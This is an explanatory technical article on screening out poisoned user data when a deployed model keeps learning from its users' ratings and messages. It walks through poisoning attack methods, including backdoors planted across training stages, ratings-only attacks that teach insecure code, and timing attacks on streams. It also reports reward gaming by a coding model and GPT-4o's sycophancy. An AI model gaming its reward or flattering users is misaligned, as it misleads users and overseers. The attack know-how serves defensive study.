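# Bayesian filtering of adversarial inputs while a deployed model keeps learning

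## Where a filter stands in a model that learns from its users

Developers train most machine-learning models on a fixed dataset, then freeze the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and serve the same model until the next release. In online learning, the developer keeps updating the model as new data arrive. If the model is already in use, those data can be what its users type and how they react to its answers. In online reinforcement of a deployed model, the developer turns those reactions into rewards and adjusts the weights so that the model's answers receive higher rewards, which means each user slightly influences how the model later responds to everyone else.

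A malicious user can supply data or ratings meant to change what the model learns, which security researchers call poisoning. An evasion attack instead uses an input designed to fool the model without changing its parameters. The attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) separates the two by timing, with poisoning during training and evasion after deployment. That distinction is less clear for a model that trains on its own traffic, because one message can both fool the model and change what it learns. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still separates them among its fourteen categories of threat to applications built on language models. It classes inputs that provoke bad output without changing the parameters as "adversarial inputs", and manipulation of a feedback channel as "live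 data poisoning".

The distinction matters in practice for a filter, which is a rule that accepts, rejects or down-weights an input before the update. A defence against evasion has to decide before the model answers, and a wrong decision turns away an honest customer. A defence against poisoning can let the model answer and then take hours to decide whether to train on the exchange, and a single mistake loses one training example.

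"Bayesian filtering of adversarial inputs" describes such a defence rather than naming one established method. Its parts come from separate literatures. Robust Bayesian statistics provides ways to keep a few extreme observations from distorting an estimate, and research on data poisoning supplies the attacks and most of the existing defences. Reinforcement learning contributes the practice of penalising a new version of a model for diverging from an older one.

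### One update cycle

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes such a loop for Composer, the coding model in Cursor's code editor. Each cycle starts with the checkpoint (the saved version of the weights) that users currently have. The editor records what people do with the model's output, and data pipelines distil billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, into reward signals. The training system uses these rewards to calculate how to adjust all the weights. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint through evaluation suites to look for significant regressions. If the results are good, the checkpoint goes live and users start reacting to it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several versions in a day.

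The updates are fast because this kind of reinforcement learning works best on data from the same model that the update will change, and every hour of delay makes the data staler. Even with fresh data, Jackson and colleagues found the signal noisy enough to need large batches.

In a reported A/B test of Composer 1.5, which gave different users different versions, the model's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, come without sample sizes or error bars, and concern an older model. Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026 (The Indian Express, *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*, 2026).

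The post covers checks for regressions and the ways the model learned to game its reward, but it describes no screen for malicious users. Cursor may have one that it does not publish. In arguing for the safety of their loop, Jackson and colleagues reason that real users are harder to cheat than a benchmark, since people trying to get work done will not reward a model for pretending. That is a fair point about reward gaming, but it does not apply to poisoners, because it assumes that the people rating the model want it to work.

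How much a dishonest rater can achieve depends on the reward, and Cursor's earlier loop for its autocomplete model, Tab, is simple enough to calculate. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If users accept a certain kind of suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

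0.75p − 0.25(1 − p),

which is positive exactly when p is above 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to show suggestions with at least a one-in-four chance of acceptance and to withhold the rest.

Suppose the model should show a suggestion only if users accept it more than 25% of the time, and honest users accept this one 20% of the time. If an attacker supplies a share ε of all reactions to the suggestion and always accepts it, the observed acceptance rate becomes 0.2(1 − ε) + ε. This passes 0.25 once ε exceeds 0.0625, so the model learns to show the suggestion when just over one reaction in sixteen is false. Cursor's production reward is more complicated, so the number is only an illustration, but the same mechanism applies. An attacker needs only enough false reactions to raise the acceptance rate past the threshold, even if most reactions still come from honest users.

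The contamination rate is the share of incoming data that an attacker controls. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day and took 1.5 to 2 hours per checkpoint, or roughly 25 to 33 million requests per cycle. Hardly anyone could supply a sixteenth of those, but an attacker could more easily supply a sixteenth of the reactions to suggestions involving one little-used software library. A contamination rate that looks negligible across all traffic can therefore be large in the part the attacker targets.

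### Four places to put a filter

An attacker's contribution passes through four stages before it reaches other users. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an outside project's rebuild of a Cursor-style loop, presents the first three as separate software components. One receives and buffers interactions, another computes rewards from users' acceptances and rejections, and a third updates the weights. The fourth stage is the finished checkpoint.

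A filter at the **input** can compare what a user has typed with what earlier data predicts. Filtering here takes the least work because the input has not yet been used in training. However, a user can follow an ordinary request with a dishonest rating, which arrives too late for this filter to check.

The **rating** may be a click, or something the operator has to interpret. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats users' follow-up messages as implicit ratings, since a follow-up can reveal that an answer was wrong or ignored an instruction. A filter on ratings has to handle misleading data from friendly users as well as hostile ones. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) fine-tuned small language models each night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. In one experiment, the judge was a separate, frozen model that read simulated users' reactions.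 It mistook users politely giving up for success, and three of the five runs collapsed. In another, set in customer service, the customers could not see whether the agent had completed their task. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customers had thanked the agent. The models had 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and the users were simulated, so these rates may not transfer to a large commercial system.

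The **weight update** combines the input with its rating. Here the operator can measure how much each example changes the model, and in which direction, and can limit the effect of any one example. An early defence that NIST describes, the Region of Non-Interest method, drops a sample from training if adding it makes the model less accurate. Testing tens of millions of interactions one at a time would be impractical in a two-hour cycle, so a live system needs a method that takes less computation.

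The finished checkpoint is the last of the four places to stop an attack, and the only one where Cursor's post describes a test before release. NIST notes that attacks that degrade a model's overall performance usually show up in standard performance metrics. An attack on a few chosen inputs may not change those metrics at all. Rejecting a checkpoint also discards the honest majority's data along with the attacker's, and does not identify the attacker.

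Most of the research on poisoning defences fits somewhere along this line. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, mostly about image classifiers, sorts the defences into six families. Training data sanitization removes suspect examples before training, which here means at the input or the rating. Robust training alters the training procedure so that no example has too much effect, and is applied at the update. Three families work on the finished model. One inspects it for signs of compromise, another cleans it, and the third reconstructs the hidden trigger an attacker has planted. The sixth, test data sanitization, screens inputs to the model in use and so protects its answers rather than its weights.

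Filtering changes what the model learns. When Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls, for instance, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

### Prior, posterior and prediction

Any filter needs some standard of what is normal, and Bayesian statistics offers a systematic way to derive one from earlier data. It represents knowledge about an unknown quantity θ as a probability distribution. The prior, p(θ), is that distribution before the latest data are taken into account; the posterior, p(θ | y), is the distribution after an observation y. Bayes' rule connects them:

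p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y).

In words, each possible value of θ gains or loses credibility according to how well it would have predicted what came in. The denominator p(y) is the prior predictive distribution, which the current belief assigns to the next observation before anyone sees it. It averages the predictions of all possible values of θ, weighted by the prior:

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ.

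A model with a single adjustable number is enough to see how these work. Let θ be users' true average preference on some scale where 0 is neutral, and let earlier data have left the prior

θ ~ N(0, 0.25),

a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.25, hence a standard deviation of 0.5. Each new rating y equals θ plus random noise of variance 1. The two variances add, so the prior predictive distribution for y is N(0, 1.25), with a standard deviation of about 1.12. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior

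θ | y ~ N(0.2y, 0.2).

The factor 0.2 is the gain, which is the prior variance divided by the predictive variance, 0.25/1.25. The update moves the estimate by this fraction of the gap between the observation and its prediction.

A plausible rating of 1 moves the estimate from 0 to 0.2. A rating of 5 moves it to 1, two prior standard deviations from where it started, and a rating of 50 would move it to 10. The posterior variance shrinks to 0.2 in all three cases, however implausible the rating. Under these assumptions, Bayesian updating doesn't stop an attacker from moving the estimate any distance by sending a large enough number. But a filter can use the prior to flag such a rating before the update takes place, because a rating at least as far from 0 as 5 has a probability of about eight in a million under the prior predictive distribution.

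KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, departs from another, Q. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. In the example, the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is 0.09 after a rating of 1 and 2.01 after a rating of 5.

Nobody can keep an exact posterior over the billions of weights in a large language model, so practical filters apply Bayesian reasoning to something smaller, such as a score that summarises the input or an estimate of one user's reliability.

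The word "filter" has two meanings here. Statisticians and engineers use "Bayesian filtering" for the running estimation of a hidden quantity from noisy observations. The classic method is the Kalman filter, which repeats the update above for each new observation, with a step in between that allows for movement in the hidden quantity. In its standard form, it rejects no observations. A spam filter holds some messages back and lets others through. A filter against poisoning has a similar purpose, and it can judge each new input against the Kalman filter's prediction.

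### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

Whether a filter works depends on the attacker, whom security researchers describe in a threat model. In a loop like Cursor's, an attacker with ordinary accounts chooses what to type and how to react, and can query the model as often as any other customer. They do not control the code, the weights or other people's data. Screening users' inputs will not stop an intruder who breaks into the update machinery, an attack that Zhang and colleagues classify as live model poisoning.

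An attacker who can only accept or reject the model's suggestions must also wait for it to produce the behaviour they want before they can reward it. Learning from users' words loosens this limit. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* compares the model's original behaviour with what it would have done in hindsight, given the user's follow-up, so the attacker's own text helps to set the target. An operator can tighten the limit by replacing users' ratings with its own labels. The attacker then controls only the input, a setting known as clean-label poisoning, which generally makes the attack harder without ruling it out.

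An attacker's knowledge ranges from full knowledge of the training data and the model (a white-box attack) to little more than the ability to send queries (a black-box attack). White-box attacks are rarely realistic against a commercial model, but they show how a defence performs in the worst case. For a filter, the attacker's knowledge of the filter itself matters most. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the filter and the model's current state, and chooses each input accordingly. Research on evasion gives a reason to plan for this attacker from the start. NIST describes a history of defences that their inventors tested against weak attacks and that stronger attacks later broke.

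An attacker's crudest aim is to make the model worse for everyone, which is called an availability attack. Integrity attacks are narrower. A targeted attack changes the model's behaviour on particular inputs, while a backdoor makes it misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears. Other attacks target whole subpopulations of inputs, and according to NIST, the number of poisoned samples they need grows with the size of the subpopulation. This supports the worry about the little-used library, because an attack on a small subpopulation needs few poisoned samples.

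The last part of the threat model is timing. Most proofs of robustness against poisoning assume a static attacker, who corrupts part of a dataset once, before training begins. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) considers attackers who observe the learning process and react to it. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* describes the set-up, in which each arriving data point has a fixed probability of being poisoned and the attacker can adjust the poison as the estimate changes. Frequent releases help such an attacker. With a new checkpoint every five hours, an attacker can see the effect of the last attempt and adjust the next one four or five times a day.

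The operator has advantages too. Cinà and colleagues list four things a defender may have: access to the training data, control of the training procedure, access to the model's parameters, and a separate set of clean validation data. A company that runs its own update loop already has the first three. The fourth, a trusted set that the defender has verified and the attacker cannot alter, takes deliberate work to build and keep current. Without it, the filter's prior is based on data from the same users it has to screen.

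## Known attacks on models that keep learning

When a model keeps learning, its examples arrive in sequence and each one changes the model that receives the next, so an attacker can also choose when to send poisoned examples. An attacker who poisons a fixed dataset cannot exploit the order of the examples, because the training procedure shuffles them.

### Poisoning a stream of examples

The early experiments used small models that update after every example, usually by online gradient descent. At step t the learner has weights wₜ and receives a labelled example zₜ. It computes the gradient of its loss ℓ (a measure of error), which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the error fastest. It then takes a step the opposite way:

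wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, zₜ).

The learning rate ηₜ sets the length of the step, much as the gain does for the scalar estimate. An attacker who alters zₜ changes this step and therefore every later version of the model.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) asked which examples in a stream an attacker should change. Their attacker knows the whole stream in advance, the learning algorithm and any defence, and may alter up to K examples. The learner's crude filter clips every feature to the range from −1 to 1, so the attacker cannot succeed with one enormous value, like the rating of 50 that moved the scalar estimate to 10. Instead, the attacker works out how a small change to each example would affect the later weights, then adjusts the chosen examples little by little in the most harmful direction.

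The best time to attack depends on whether the attacker cares only about the final model or wants to damage every version. Suppose the scalar estimate's gain stays at 0.2, as it might if users' preferences drift, and one of ten ratings is a false 5 where an honest user would have given 0. If the false rating comes last, it raises the final estimate by 1. Coming first, it raises the final estimate by only 0.13, because each of the nine honest updates that follow removes a fifth of the remaining error. But an attacker who wants to distort all ten successive estimates does better by going first, because the ten errors then add up to about 4.5 instead of 1.

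Wang and Chaudhuri found much the same pattern with linear classifiers on streams of 400 examples, taken from handwritten digits, pictures of footwear, emails and synthetic data. When the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, attacks on the final model concentrated near the end of the stream, while attacks on every version of the model concentrated at the start or spread out evenly. When the learning rate fell quickly, the early examples mattered most whichever the attacker targeted, because the later ones hardly moved the weights. The learner with the quickly falling rate was also the most vulnerable of the three, because its model depended on so few examples.

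A language model that updates on large batches will not react as strongly to any single example, but Wang and Chaudhuri's practical advice still applies. They recommend methods in which no version of the model depends heavily on a few inputs, such as averaging the weights over many recent steps. They did not test whether this works.

No real attacker knows the whole stream in advance. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, removed that assumption. Their attacker sees the current model and each example as it arrives, and can alter the example before the learner receives it, but doesn't know what will come next or the distribution that produces it. They treat the attack as a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time. The learner is the system, and the altered examples are the controls. At every step the attacker pays

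cost = λ × (how far the model is from the attacker's goal) + (how much the attacker altered the example),

where λ sets the relative importance of the two terms. The attacker tries to minimise the sum of these costs over time, with later costs counting slightly less. To do so, the attacker estimates the distribution of the data from the examples so far, plans many steps ahead on imagined future data, carries out only the first step of the plan, and then plans again.

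In a simple test, the learner tracked the centres of two clusters of numbers. The true centres were −1 and 1, the learner started from −2 and 2, and the attacker wanted to push its estimates to −3 and 3. Over 500 steps, the attacker's total loss was 3,643 if it left the data alone. A greedy attacker, which minimised only the current step's loss, did little better at 3,372. The planning attacker reduced the loss to 1,265, close to the 1,256 of an attacker that knew all the future data. In ten experiments on real datasets, greedy attacks again barely improved on no attack. The planning attacker matched the one that knew the future data in the seven experiments where it could look 80 steps ahead.

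Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the attacker loses by not knowing the distribution. With the settings they used, the limit is of little use because it is larger than the highest possible total cost unless the attacker's estimate of the distribution is accurate to within about 1%. The experiments are better evidence that not knowing the future is only a minor handicap.

The planner succeeds by making large alterations early, until the model is near the target, and then holding it there with small ones. A filter is therefore most likely to catch the attack in the opening rounds, although an attacker who knows the filter can treat rejection as another penalty and plan around it. The attacker in these experiments could also alter every example that reached the learner, whereas a malicious user can only add their own examples to those from other users.

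### Quiet preparation, then one damaging step

An operator who tracks a model's accuracy may notice a gradual decline and stop training. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed an attack to evade this kind of monitoring. Its first phase leaves accuracy roughly unchanged but makes the model unusually sensitive to one particular batch of data. Training on that batch then damages the model.

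Let V be a set of validation data and S the next training batch, and write L(V) and L(S) for the model's loss on each. A step of gradient descent on S, with learning rate β, changes the loss on V by approximately

−β ∇L(V) · ∇L(S).

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly similar directions. They normally do, which is why training on one batch of photographs makes a model better at classifying others. During the quiet phase, the attacker sends altered examples that move the weights until the two gradients point in opposing directions. Training on S then raises the error on V. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with S, so a filter that inspects this final batch may find nothing wrong.

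The most dramatic result comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices each compute an update to a shared model and send that update, rather than their data, to a central server. The model classified small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten categories. After 1,000 steps of poisoning, its accuracy was still 82.09%, but a single step on a clean batch then reduced it to 27.66%. However, the attacker altered the updates themselves, which a chatbot user cannot do.

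Pang and colleagues also simulated online learning, where the attacker can only make slight changes to the images, and the attack did much less damage. After the quiet phase, a step on a clean batch lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points, and a step on a batch that the attacker had also poisoned lowered it by up to 12. The 12-point figure slightly overstates the attack's effect, because the experimenters also changed a setting of the training algorithm to reach it. Without that change, the largest drop was 11 points. In most of these runs, the attacker altered every image in every batch. When the attacker controlled only a tenth of each batch, accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points.

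Defences were only partly effective. Four standard anomaly detectors rated the examples from the quiet phase as more normal than those from an ordinary poisoning attack. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, worked better when the cap was tight. In the federated simulation on CIFAR-10, the tightest cap on an update's overall length kept accuracy above 76%, while a cap a hundred times looser let it fall as low as 21%. Capping each number in the update separately protected the model less, and even the tightest such cap let accuracy fall to 64%. Tight clipping also slows learning from legitimate data, which is a real drawback for a company that wants to ship several versions a day.

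### When false rewards can work

In reinforcement learning, an attacker can falsify the rewards without changing the inputs. Most researchers studying this look for attacks that succeed. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) instead ask when an attack can succeed with little change to the rewards.

They answer the question for linear Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, an agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. In the linear version, each state and action has a list of numerical features, φ(s, a), and the expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, φ(s, a) · θ. The transition probabilities are also linear in the features. The attacker wants the agent to follow a target policy, which is a particular choice of action in each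 state, and can change any reward before the agent sees it. They measure the effort an attack takes by the total size of these changes.

An attack counts as cheap if its cost grows more slowly than the number of training episodes, T, while the agent follows the target policy in all but a vanishing share of them. To find out whether such an attack exists, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues search for a false set of weights, θ†, that satisfies these conditions:

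- The reward for the target action stays the same, so the attacker pays nothing once the agent behaves as the attacker wants.
- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action looks better in the long run than any other action, by a margin of at least ε.
- The false weights stay within a fixed size limit.

An attack can succeed with little manipulation exactly when the largest possible ε is greater than zero. Finding this ε is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves efficiently when there are finitely many states and actions.

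A case with one state and two actions illustrates the conditions. Action A earns 0.8, action B earns 0.4, and the attacker wants the agent to choose B. If a separate weight determines each reward, the attacker can report a reward of 0 whenever the agent tries A. The agent soon settles on B, whose reward the attacker leaves unchanged, and the attacker rarely has to intervene again.

Now suppose one weight θ determines both rewards, so that A's reward is θ and B's is θ/2. If the attacker leaves B's reward at 0.4, θ must be 0.8, and A still looks better. The attacker would have to make the agent's estimate of θ negative, which means falsifying B's reward as well as A's in every round of the attack. The total amount of falsification now grows in proportion to T.

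The difference is in how the agent generalises. If what it learns about one action also applies to another, an attacker cannot easily change what the agent learns about just one of them. Whether an attack is possible therefore depends on the problem's structure as well as the learning algorithm.

Real tasks are rarely linear, so the team trained linear approximations of three standard control problems: a running robot, a car climbing a hill, and a pendulum. Because training involves chance, some approximations of the same task were vulnerable according to the theory and others were robust. The team collected 100 of each and attacked them. Attacks succeeded on 97% to 100% of those predicted to be vulnerable and failed on 88% to 95% of those predicted to be robust, depending on the task and the measure of success. These results for the approximations don't guarantee anything about the original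 tasks, and a large language model is much further from the linear setting.

The result also offers less protection against manipulated user ratings than the word "robust" suggests. It means only that no attack can succeed if its total manipulation grows more slowly than T. An attacker who supplies a constant share of all ratings can manipulate an amount proportional to T, so the theorem does not rule that attack out. The false acceptances in the earlier autocomplete example are such an attack, making up one in sixteen reactions for as long as it continues. However, the attacker in the theorem can rewrite every reward the agent receives, which no ordinary user can do.

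### What a user can do with ratings alone

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who has only an ordinary user's access. The attacker chooses the prompts and gives each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the model writes every answer.

The attack relies on randomness in the model's output. The attacker can't upvote a false claim that the model never makes, and gains little by upvoting one that it always makes. So the attacker words the request to make both the false answer and an honest one likely, and upvotes the false one when it appears. In checks of this step, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the false answer 47% of the time, Zephyr-7B-beta 68%, and GPT-5 43%, so this step also worked on a much stronger model. The experimenters did not train GPT-5 on the ratings.

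Most of the experiments used a training method called KTO, which learns from individual answers marked good or bad. It compares the model in training, π, with a reference policy, π_ref, which is the earlier version that training penalises the model for departing from. For a prompt x and an answer y, the comparison is

r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

which is zero at the start and rises as the new model becomes more likely to give that answer. The loss for one rated answer is

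1 − σ(f β [r(x, y) − z(x)]).

Here f is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, β is a constant, and z(x) is the KL divergence of the new model from the reference policy. An upvote therefore raises r and a downvote lowers it. Because σ is steepest near zero, a rating has the most effect before the model has moved away from the reference policy, and less once the model already favours the answer.

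In the standard experiment, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them from the attacker. The rest came from a public collection of ordinary preference data. To find an upper limit, they also ran a version in which an attacker with privileged access could write false answers straight into the training data. The table gives the share of tests in which the trained model chose or produced what the attacker wanted.

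| Attacker's aim | Access | Training method | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in invented entities | Privileged | KTO | 97% | 93% |
| Belief in invented entities | Ordinary user | KTO | 51% to 65%, from 5% before | Little effect at this scale |
| False financial news | Ordinary user | KTO | 80.7%, from 34% before | Little effect at this scale |
| Insecure code | Ordinary user | KTO | 53% | 60% |
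| Belief in invented entities | Ordinary user | DPO | 11% | 5% |

The figures of 97% and 93% show how much preference training can change a model's factual claims, but no ordinary user could produce them this way. With ordinary access, the attack on invented facts worked mainly in multiple-choice tests, where the false claim is among the options and the model only has to select it. In open-ended answers, the model reverted to the facts from its earlier training, even when 40% of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the rate of false answers reached 16%.

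The attack on code was more successful. It taught the model to switch off a security check when fetching data over the internet, and the model did this in 60% of its own solutions. This is probably because the model could already produce both the secure and the insecure pattern, so the ratings only had to make the insecure one more likely. If this holds more widely, operators should worry more about false ratings that reinforce a model's existing bad behavior than about ratings that teach it a new claim.

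DPO (direct preference optimisation) learns from pairs of answers, one of which the user prefers. The paper describes DPO's results as comparable to KTO's, but DPO's 11% is far below KTO's 51% and not much above the 5% that the model scored before any attack. This suggests that the choice of training method matters a good deal, although one small experiment is not enough to be sure.

A general test of the finished checkpoint would probably have missed all of this. Scores on TinyMMLU, a short exam covering many subjects, barely changed in most of the experiments, and they rose by 2% in the experiment on false news.

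### Poison spread across training stages

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training follows, using either DPO (direct preference optimisation) or a separate reward model. The reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, then scores the language model's answers during reinforcement learning. The standard algorithm for this reinforcement learning is PPO (proximal policy optimisation).

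In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that poison more than one of these stages. They planted a backdoor that made models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests when a prompt contained a certain phrase. In the fine-tuning stage, poisoning 90 of the 24,500 examples, or 2% of those that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, was enough to make the backdoor work more than 90% of the time.

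Preference training on clean data, with either DPO or PPO, then reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero in models of every size. The backdoor would appear to be gone to an operator who tested for it at this point.

Poisoning the preference data as well as the refusal examples restored the backdoor. In the smallest model, the backdoor worked every time after the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22) and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 1% of the pairs used for DPO. Poisoning only the refusal examples had no effect, even at 4%, while the attacker had to poison 2% of the preference pairs for the backdoor to work every time without any poisoned refusal examples.

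Sanderson and colleagues describe this as a better use of a fixed 1.5% poisoning budget. That comparison is loose, because 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs are shares of different datasets, so their sum does not give a number of examples. Still, poison in one stage clearly made poison in the other more effective.

With PPO, the two stages depended on each other even more. Flipping 5% of the preference pairs or poisoning the fine-tuning data had almost no effect alone. Doing both reactivated the backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest one. A clean stage in between offered some protection. The backdoor from fine-tuning stayed mostly suppressed when developers ran clean DPO next, then PPO with a poisoned reward model.

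Sanderson and colleagues tested two or three long stages, and their attackers could edit the training data directly. A deployed model that updates every few hours goes through far more stages. Traces of one attack could plausibly survive several clean updates and make a later attack easier. If so, judging each cycle's data separately would underestimate the danger. Nobody has shown this for ordinary user ratings.

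### Why percentages can mislead

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against the safety argument that, in a large training set, one attacker's data will be too diluted by everyone else's to do harm. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, including in each training set a small number of documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

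The number of documents the attacker needed stayed almost constant because the trigger phrase did not occur in the clean data. More clean data therefore did not give the model more evidence of how to respond to it. If success had depended on the percentage of poisoned documents, the attacker would have needed over 20 times as many for the largest model.

The scalar estimate behaves the same way. Its prior carries as much weight as four ratings of 0. Suppose an attacker submits ten ratings of 5. If 1,000 honest users have rated the same thing at 0, the estimate is 50/1,014, or about 0.05. If only the attacker has rated it, the estimate is 50/14, or about 3.6, no matter how many ratings other users give to other things.

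Hillel and colleagues found a similar effect with ratings. In their experiment on false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones still led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the weights in one direction, while the clean ones are about other subjects, so they push in unrelated directions and do not cancel the poisoned ones. The clean data came from a general collection, so no honest user in the experiment marked the false headlines as wrong, whereas some users of a real product would if the subject were popular.

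The percentage of malicious data is a good measure of danger only if the honest data bear on the same question as the poisoned data, as they do for reactions to a single autocomplete suggestion. Even if a filter is built on the correct assumption that at most 1% of the data is malicious, it could still let through enough of it for an attacker to create a backdoor.

The number 250 is not a general threshold either, because it comes from one simple backdoor and from whole documents that the attacker wrote freely. Those documents averaged well over a thousand tokens each and carried much more information than a thumbs-up does.

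### What has happened in practice

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that a group of users had coordinated an attack on a vulnerability in the system. The evidence that this was data poisoning is incomplete, though security writers often cite Tay as an example of it. Some of the worst messages appeared because users could tell Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Microsoft did not explain in detail how the system learned, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its behaviour came from changes to the model.

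Attacks on Gmail's spam classifier are a clearer example of an attack through feedback. The classifier learns from users who mark messages as "not spam". In *Attacks against machine learning — an overview* (2018), Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate to throw the classifier off. He counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. His account shows that organised attackers consider this worth their effort, but it does not measure how far they moved the classifier. His recommendations include preventing any small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large part of the training data.

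Feedback can also damage a model without any attacker. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

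Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the results of its tests and of a trial with a small number of users had looked good. A filter designed to find malicious users would not have helped, since the people giving these ratings could all have been sincere.

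## Scoring an input by how well past data predicted it

The simplest Bayesian filter rejects any input that is very improbable given earlier data. This stops extreme values but is weaker against poisoned inputs that resemble ordinary data. With images and text, the probabilities can also be misleading.

### The basic test

For each input, the filter:

1. works out the prior predictive distribution from the current belief;
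2. scores the input by the probability of a value at least as far from the prediction;
3. compares this score with a threshold that the operator has chosen, such as 1%;
4. updates the belief if the score is above the threshold, and otherwise discards the input and leaves the belief unchanged.

In the running example, the prior of N(0, 0.25) gives a prior predictive distribution of N(0, 1.25). A normal distribution has 99% of its probability within 2.576 standard deviations of the mean. A 99% test therefore accepts ratings within

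2.576 × √1.25 ≈ 2.88

of zero. Without a filter, a rating of 6 would move the estimate from 0 to 1.2. Its score is about eight in a hundred million, so the filter discards it. A rating of 2.8 has a score of 1.2%, passes, and moves the estimate by 0.56.

A single accepted rating can move the estimate by at most 0.2 × 2.88, or about 0.58. The test does not limit the combined effect of many ratings, and an attacker can send one after another just inside the threshold.

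The protection also depends on how much the operator already knows. If the prior variance were 4 instead of 0.25, the predictive variance would be 5, the test would accept ratings up to 5.76, and the gain would be 0.8, so one accepted rating could move the estimate by 4.6. A filter for a new product, or for a rarely used part of an old one, starts with this weakness.

The test also can't distinguish malicious ratings from a real change in users' preferences. If a redesign raised users' average preference to 2, the filter would reject 19% of the honest ratings, all from the high end, and the estimate would take longer to reach the new average.

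### The probability that an input is poisoned

A low score means that the input would be unusual if it were honest. Whether it is probably poison also depends on how common poison is and what it looks like. Bayes' rule combines these. Let ε be the contamination rate, p_clean(y) the prior predictive density, and p_poison(y) the density of the attacker's inputs. Then

P(poison | y) = ε p_poison(y) / [ε p_poison(y) + (1 − ε) p_clean(y)].

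Suppose that 1% of ratings are poison, spread evenly between −10 and 10. The poison density is then 1/20, or 0.05, everywhere in that range, and the formula gives these results:

| Rating | Density if clean | Probability of poison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.357 | 0.1% |
| 2.8 | 0.0155 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 0.0006 | 46% |
| 6 | 0.0000002 | 99.96% |

A rating of 6 is almost certainly poison, while a rating of 2.8 is about 97% likely to be honest. A rating of 4 is slightly more likely to be honest than poison. Only about one honest rating in 3,000 would be that far from zero, but poison is rare and seldom lands near 4 either.

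By this calculation, the 99% test is strict. A rating of 2.88, right at the test's threshold, has a 96% chance of being clean, so rejecting it makes sense only if training on a poisoned rating is at least 26 times as harmful as losing an honest one. That may well be true in a system that receives millions of ratings, but the operator should choose the threshold by weighing these harms rather than use 99% by convention.

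The formula's result depends on ε and p_poison, which the operator has to supply. Raising the contamination rate ε from 1% to 10% raises the chance that a 2.8 is poison from 3% to 26%. If ε stays at 1% but the attacker sends only ratings between 2.5 and 2.9, that chance rises to 62%. The 97% chance that a 2.8 is not poison therefore applies to an attacker who picks numbers at random, which few attackers would do.

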